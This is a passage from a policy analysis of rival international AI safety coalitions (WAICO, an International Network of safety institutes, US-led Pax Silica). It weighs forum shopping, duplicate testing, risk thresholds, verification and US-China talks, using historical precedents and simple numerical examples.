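One fear is forum shopping, in which a government or company chooses the body with the weakest requirements. American officials feared the AIIB would encourage this, but its joint loans with the World Bank did not confirm their fear. WAICO has no safety rules yet and the Network has no risk thresholds, so neither can yet undercut the other.

Pressure for lighter rules also comes from the United States. In June 2026, 35 economies signed a US-sponsored joint statement on AI. Its opening lines, reproduced in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, refer to trusted partnership, technological progress and economic security. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the commitment as pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A company looking for a lenient regulator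 could therefore find one without turning to Shanghai.

Another fear is that developers would have to pass the same kind of test twice. The Cartagena Protocol had a similar effect on exporters of genetically modified crops. But repeating a safety test can be useful. Suppose two institutes have independent tests that each wrongly clear a dangerous model one time in ten. If a developer must pass both, a dangerous model gets through one time in a hundred. If the developer can choose which result to submit, the figure rises to 19 in a hundred, because either mistake is enough. The second test adds less if both institutes use the same benchmark, since they will tend to make the same mistakes. The harm from duplication depends mostly on whether regulators require both results or accept either.

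Poor countries' interest in development might also push severe risks off the agenda. Commodities came to dominate UNCTAD's calendar this way, whereas the ITU gave development its own sector. WAICO has one Council and one Secretariat, and its agreement reserves no money or staff for work on dangerous capabilities. The countries already involved have also turned to other subjects. The Network removed the word "safety" from its name, and the June statement is mainly about investment and supply chains.

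The last fear is that one member would run the coalition. China has no veto in WAICO, but it could gain influence by funding it, as the UAE did in IRENA. A more direct route would be through cheap Chinese open-weight models. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that these models could entrench Chinese standards as they spread, helping Chinese exporters and raising costs for American companies. They are as concerned with American market share as with safety, and the earlier evidence is mixed. Huawei's foreign customers kept to common specifications because their equipment had to be compatible. Chatbots don't need to be compatible with one another, so a government that adopts a Chinese model may well adopt the tests that come with it.

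One member can dominate a coalition without fragmenting standards. If China told WAICO's Secretariat to use the Network's test methods, China's influence would help unify the rules. The Network also has a dominant member, since its first guidance drew most heavily on an American draft. Fragmentation depends on whether the leading members of the two coalitions want the same rule, which varies with the kind of rule.

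### From test methods to inspections

AI safety rules can be sorted into test methods, risk thresholds, developers' duties and verification, meaning checks that governments and companies are doing what they promised. Agreement gets harder in that order because each kind of rule depends on the one before it and requires governments to give up more. A threshold is meaningless without an agreed test, a duty needs a threshold to trigger it, and verification needs a duty to check.

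**Test methods.** An institute loses nothing by adopting another's way of measuring whether a model can write malicious code. The interests that divided China and Intel over Wi-Fi are also weaker here, because benchmarks earn few licence fees. The main obstacle is that some tests contain dangerous material, which governments will not share with a rival. Rival coalitions could most easily agree on methods for grading answers, handling refusals and reporting uncertainty, because these contain little that is secret.

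Two governments can accept the same test result and still set different risk thresholds for releasing a model. Suppose that delaying a model to add safeguards would cost the developer's home country 3 units of income. Releasing it without them carries some chance of a disaster that would cost the world 100 units, of which the home country would bear 20. The home country gains from the delay only if the chance of disaster is above 15 per cent, since 15 per cent of 20 is 3. The world as a whole gains if the chance is above 3 per cent. If an agreed test put the chance at 8 per cent, the home government would release the model and almost everyone else would want it held back.

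Real tests do not yield such a precise probability, and countries without developers would also lose something from a delay, such as a better medical tool. But the example explains why the states that host AI companies tend to prefer looser limits. A similar dispute over genetically modified crops kept American and European rules different for decades. Vague wording can hide the disagreement. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global AI governance* that every G20 member supports fairness in AI, yet the EU's approach is to ban facial recognition in the name of fairness, while China allows systems that recognise ethnicity in the name of social stability.

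**Developers' duties.** A duty might require a company to delay a release, report an incident or let outsiders examine a model. Its cost depends on whether foreign competitors have the same duty. If a foreign rival can release without delay and takes the company's customers, the cost in the example might double from 3 units to 6. The home government would then want a delay only if the chance of disaster were above 30 per cent. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the others to impose the duty first.

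The UN's code on transnational corporations broke down at a comparable point, because each side wanted strong enforcement only against the other. Leaving the matter to industry has a different weakness because, as Roberts and colleagues note, companies do much of the work in standards bodies and gain least from strict protections. Duties are more likely to spread through the law of a large market, such as the EU's AI Act, than through a vote in either coalition.

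To verify compliance, inspectors would need to see data centres, training records or the models themselves, which companies and security services guard closely. Suppose a company saves $3 million by breaking a rule and loses $10 million if inspectors find out. Inspections would deter it only if they caught more than 30 per cent of violations. Occasional visits arranged weeks ahead would probably catch fewer.

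The earlier cases provide no model for inspecting AI companies. The ITU can manage without inspectors partly because a satellite on the wrong frequency interferes with other users, who complain, whereas a skipped safety test affects nobody until something goes wrong. OpenAI's founders and the UN secretary-general have suggested an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Roberts and colleagues consider such proposals out of step with present politics.

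| Kind of rule | What governments would give up | Closest precedent | Prospect of a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Staff time, and some control over wording | Shared mobile-phone specifications | Good, except for dangerous material |
| Risk thresholds | Freedom to decide how much risk to accept | Genetically modified crops | Poor, except for extreme risks that all fear |
| Developers' duties | Some of their companies' lead | UN corporate code | Mostly through the law of large markets |
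| Verification | Commercial and military secrets | None among these cases | Only with American and Chinese consent |

### Washington's warning

Governments might agree on test methods and still be unable to meet, if belonging to one coalition meant losing their place in another. In 2026 the American government considered imposing such a condition through Pax Silica, the coalition on AI supply chains that India had joined in February. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States were the first to sign its declaration, on 12 December 2025, according to *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports that the EU signed on 25 June 2026. By August the coalition had 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, according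 to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

Pax Silica deals with minerals, chips, energy and investment. It sets no safety standards, but it does compete over principles. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads it, described it as shaping an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). He objected to the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty", which he thought would lead countries to make duplicate investments. A month later, China put the same phrase at the centre of a position paper for a UN meeting on cyber security, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). In Morse and Keohane's terms, the United States was creating a competing regime, even though it is the leading power in the field.

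On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement (carried by ChinaTechNews as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). The draft included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and described Pax Silica as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", without naming China. An unnamed American official told Reuters that countries could not have it both ways.

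There is no public confirmation that the department sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when it would be sent or whether officials would change it first. A week later, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) noted that the department had not publicly adopted the draft's position. In mid-September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* still described the warning as a signal from Washington.

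Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It signed the American declaration in June and the Chinese agreement in July, in keeping with its long practice of working with rival powers at once. Its uranium gives it bargaining power, because expelling it from Pax Silica would also hurt the United States. The Times of Central Asia reports that Kazakhstan mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and that Kazakh uranium made up 28 per cent of deliveries to American civilian reactors.

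Kazakh officials did not comment on the draft, but their academy of sciences agreed on 18 August to build an AI research platform with its Chinese counterpart, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Neighbouring Uzbekistan has signed the WAICO agreement and wants closer ties with American companies. Bobur Khodjaev, a presidential aide there, said that the United States had the most advanced chips and models, that China's open ones were much cheaper, and that "we would like to have access to both."

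The threat of exclusion from Pax Silica is only as strong as the benefits of membership, and it had delivered few by the summer. Bean, who supports the initiative, lists the criticisms that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and finds few tangible results so far. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. By November Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The Common Fund for Commodities lost its members' interest during a similar gap between promise and payment. But access to American chips is worth far more than the fund, and a government that feared losing that access might give up WAICO even if Pax Silica offered little.

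On 15 November ten governments signed a further declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They proposed five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience, according to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026). In the declaration, security means preventing theft of technology and hostile control of ports, power systems and networks. It does not address whether a model might itself be dangerous. Bureaucracy Times found that the governments had left open how they would carry out the commitments.

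Signing Pax Silica brought India closer to the United States but did not bring it into the International Network, where its engineers could have helped write tests. Kazakhstan's absence from the San Francisco meeting proves little, because most Pax Silica members were also absent. Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join the pact later.

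The pressure matters for safety standards mainly because at least seven of the Network's ten members are also in Pax Silica. If the American government applied the draft letter's logic to the Network, Kenya would have to choose between the joint tests and WAICO, and the Network would lose its only African member. Nothing indicates that the American government plans this, but it would fragment testing faster than anything in WAICO's agreement, and the incumbents would be the ones causing it.

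### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could also settle some questions without either coalition. When President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, 2026). AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes this as the end of a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. The summit also eased the technology dispute a little. According to a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the United States relaxed some controls on AI chips, and China suspended its export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November.

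In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practice, without formal negotiations like those for arms control. The talks would cover cyber threats, AI help with making weapons, and reliability failures, but not export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. They also want technical experts to join the senior officials, citing a meeting in Geneva that stalled in 2024. The narrow agenda makes progress more likely, but without open-source policy the talks would not address one of the main ways a dangerous capability could spread.

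If the talks produced a shared way to test whether models help with cyberattacks, it could reach the Network through its American member and WAICO through China. Both groups would then share a method that nearly every other government had no say in. Later entrants would be in the position China was in with the telegraph in 1865, even as members of a coalition created to prevent that. Brazil might accept the method anyway, because a safe model is useful to it whoever wrote the test.

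Scholars differ on how much the United States and China can do together. Roberts and colleagues suggest that agreement among China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, because so few places can build or regulate advanced AI. They leave aside whether others would see this as legitimate. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and see limited scope for the United States and China to cooperate in bodies such as the UN. But they think no broad agreement on military AI is possible until those two countries agree.

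### Where the analogy fails

Advanced AI differs from the subjects of the earlier disputes in ways that change what a coalition can achieve.

| | Commodities | Satellite orbits | Renewable energy | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the technology or supply | Many producing countries, with buyers and lenders mostly in rich ones | A few satellite operators at first | Manufacturers in several competing countries | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
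| What later entrants can withhold | Oil, for a time; little else | Ground-station licences and respect for others' frequencies | Very little | Customers, minerals, local data and reviewers |
| How harm crosses borders | Through prices | As interference with other satellites | Slowly, through the climate | Quickly, through attacks and copied models |

The ITU's majority had bargaining power in 1988 because satellite operators needed other governments to keep off their frequencies. A company training a model in California or Hangzhou doesn't need similar cooperation from Kenya or Indonesia, so later entrants have less to bargain with unless they control something like Kazakhstan's uranium or, like India, a market that the companies want. This weakens the hope that WAICO's smaller members could force incumbents to rewrite their rules. China's position is different because it is one of the two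 powers that any rule on advanced models has to bind, whereas in most of the earlier cases the challenger wanted access to something the incumbents had.

Open-weight models also differ from satellites and power stations because they can't be recalled. Once a model is published, anyone can copy it, a user with some skill can retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and no later test, threshold or inspection can bring the copies back. If one country's rules allow the release of a model that would help someone make a pathogen, people in every other country are exposed. A separate Wi-Fi standard, by contrast, would mostly have burdened the country that chose it.

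Before the Beijing summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that a system built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can cause catastrophic harm anywhere, and expected Chinese models to match the hacking abilities of the leading American ones soon. In the earlier bargaining example, this shared risk makes a common rule more valuable to both sides. But it does little to reduce the gains from going alone, because AI tests don't need to be compatible the way telephones do. A model that passed a Chinese test will run just as well in a country that trusts only British ones. In this respect, safety testing is more like development lending, where two systems can continue side by side, than like the internet.

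The orbital plan took nine years to negotiate, several times longer than any particular AI test would stay useful, which weakens the comparison further. Slow-moving coalitions might still agree on who may attend meetings, how to report results and which institute to call after an accident, since these questions do not change with each new model.

Despite these differences, the earlier cases are still useful guides to how governments behave, for example when a host pays an agency's bills or a bloc's members accept separate deals. They are less useful for judging how much damage a split would do, because none of them is a close parallel.

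### One organisation or several

Scholars were debating whether to centralise AI governance before either coalition existed. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared the arguments using the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. A single organisation would save governments the expense of attending many meetings, would have more political weight, and could discourage forum shopping. But it might be slow to change, and it would face a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership, since strict rules keep some states out. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that much depends on the design, and that locking in a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist, and recommended monitoring whether the separate bodies were organising themselves or failing to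 do the job.

Later work has mostly accepted that there will be several bodies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides the work into four tasks that different groups of countries could take on: building scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, sharing benefits, and protecting collective security. The paper warned that rival powers might then create institutions to undermine one another, and it praised Britain for inviting China to the first AI safety summit in 2023. WAICO and Pax Silica both appeared within the next three years, which bears out the warning.

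Roberts and colleagues want to strengthen existing bodies and the links between them, which they describe as weak. They see no harm in groups working separately on different problems, such as autonomous weapons and companies' risk management, but think isolation is damaging where governments need common principles. Declarations have also achieved little by themselves. All of UNESCO's 193 members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by early 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to implement it.

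Kerry and colleagues make the strongest case for having many institutions. They compare AI governance to the internet, where traffic can take another route if one fails, and see overlapping efforts as experiments, some of which will succeed. But the internet can do without a central authority only because all its networks share the Internet Protocol. Safety institutes would need something similar, such as an agreed format for reporting results, before one could fill in for another.

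These authors disagree less about WAICO than their papers' titles suggest. Cihon and colleagues would tolerate a second body if it coordinated with the first, and Kerry and colleagues would welcome it as an experiment on the same condition. They differ mainly over how likely governments are to coordinate without anyone in charge. The euro crisis, in which lenders made overlapping institutions cooperate, supports the optimists, while the clash between the Cartagena Protocol and the WTO supports the pessimists.

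### Three outcomes and their signs

The coalitions could converge on shared methods, take on different roles, or split. Each outcome would leave evidence in published documents, probably before the governments admitted to any change.

| Outcome | Signs to look for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | WAICO cites ISO standards or the Network's guidance; institutes from both sides run a joint test; the Network admits India, Brazil or an observer from WAICO | No such step by WAICO or the Network; an American and Chinese dialogue agreed |
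| Different jobs | WAICO spends its money on training and supplying systems and writes no tests; Kenya stays in both; the UN's panel supplies evidence that both use | The closest to present practice, though WAICO has barely started |
| Split | WAICO publishes tests that give conflicting results; regulators reject results from the other side; countries leave one coalition to remain in the other | A draft letter, with no known departures |

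Shared methods would be the most useful outcome, and work on them could begin without a treaty. Singapore, a member of the Network, and Malaysia, a member of WAICO, could test the same model in Malay, publish both sets of scores and explain any differences.

If WAICO and the AI safety networks did different jobs, people who hope that WAICO will make AI safer would be disappointed, but little damage would be done. The danger is that governments would mistake a training programme for a safety programme. A country could send a hundred officials to Shanghai for training, join a council and buy a model, and still have nobody able to tell whether the model helps criminals.

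The clearest sign that safety standards had split would be a regulator refusing a sound test because of which country ran it, or a developer having to prepare two versions of the same safety report. Differently named tests and hostile speeches can be mistaken for a split, but they are not evidence of one. A split may first appear in procurement rules, because a ministry buying a chatbot must specify which test the seller has to pass.

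The outcome could also differ by kind of rule. The coalitions might share ways of grading models' answers, keep different thresholds, leave developers' duties to national law, and have no verification. That would be a partial success by the standards of most of the earlier cases. Whether it would be enough depends on how dangerous the next models are, which cannot be predicted from the history of tin, satellites and wind turbines.
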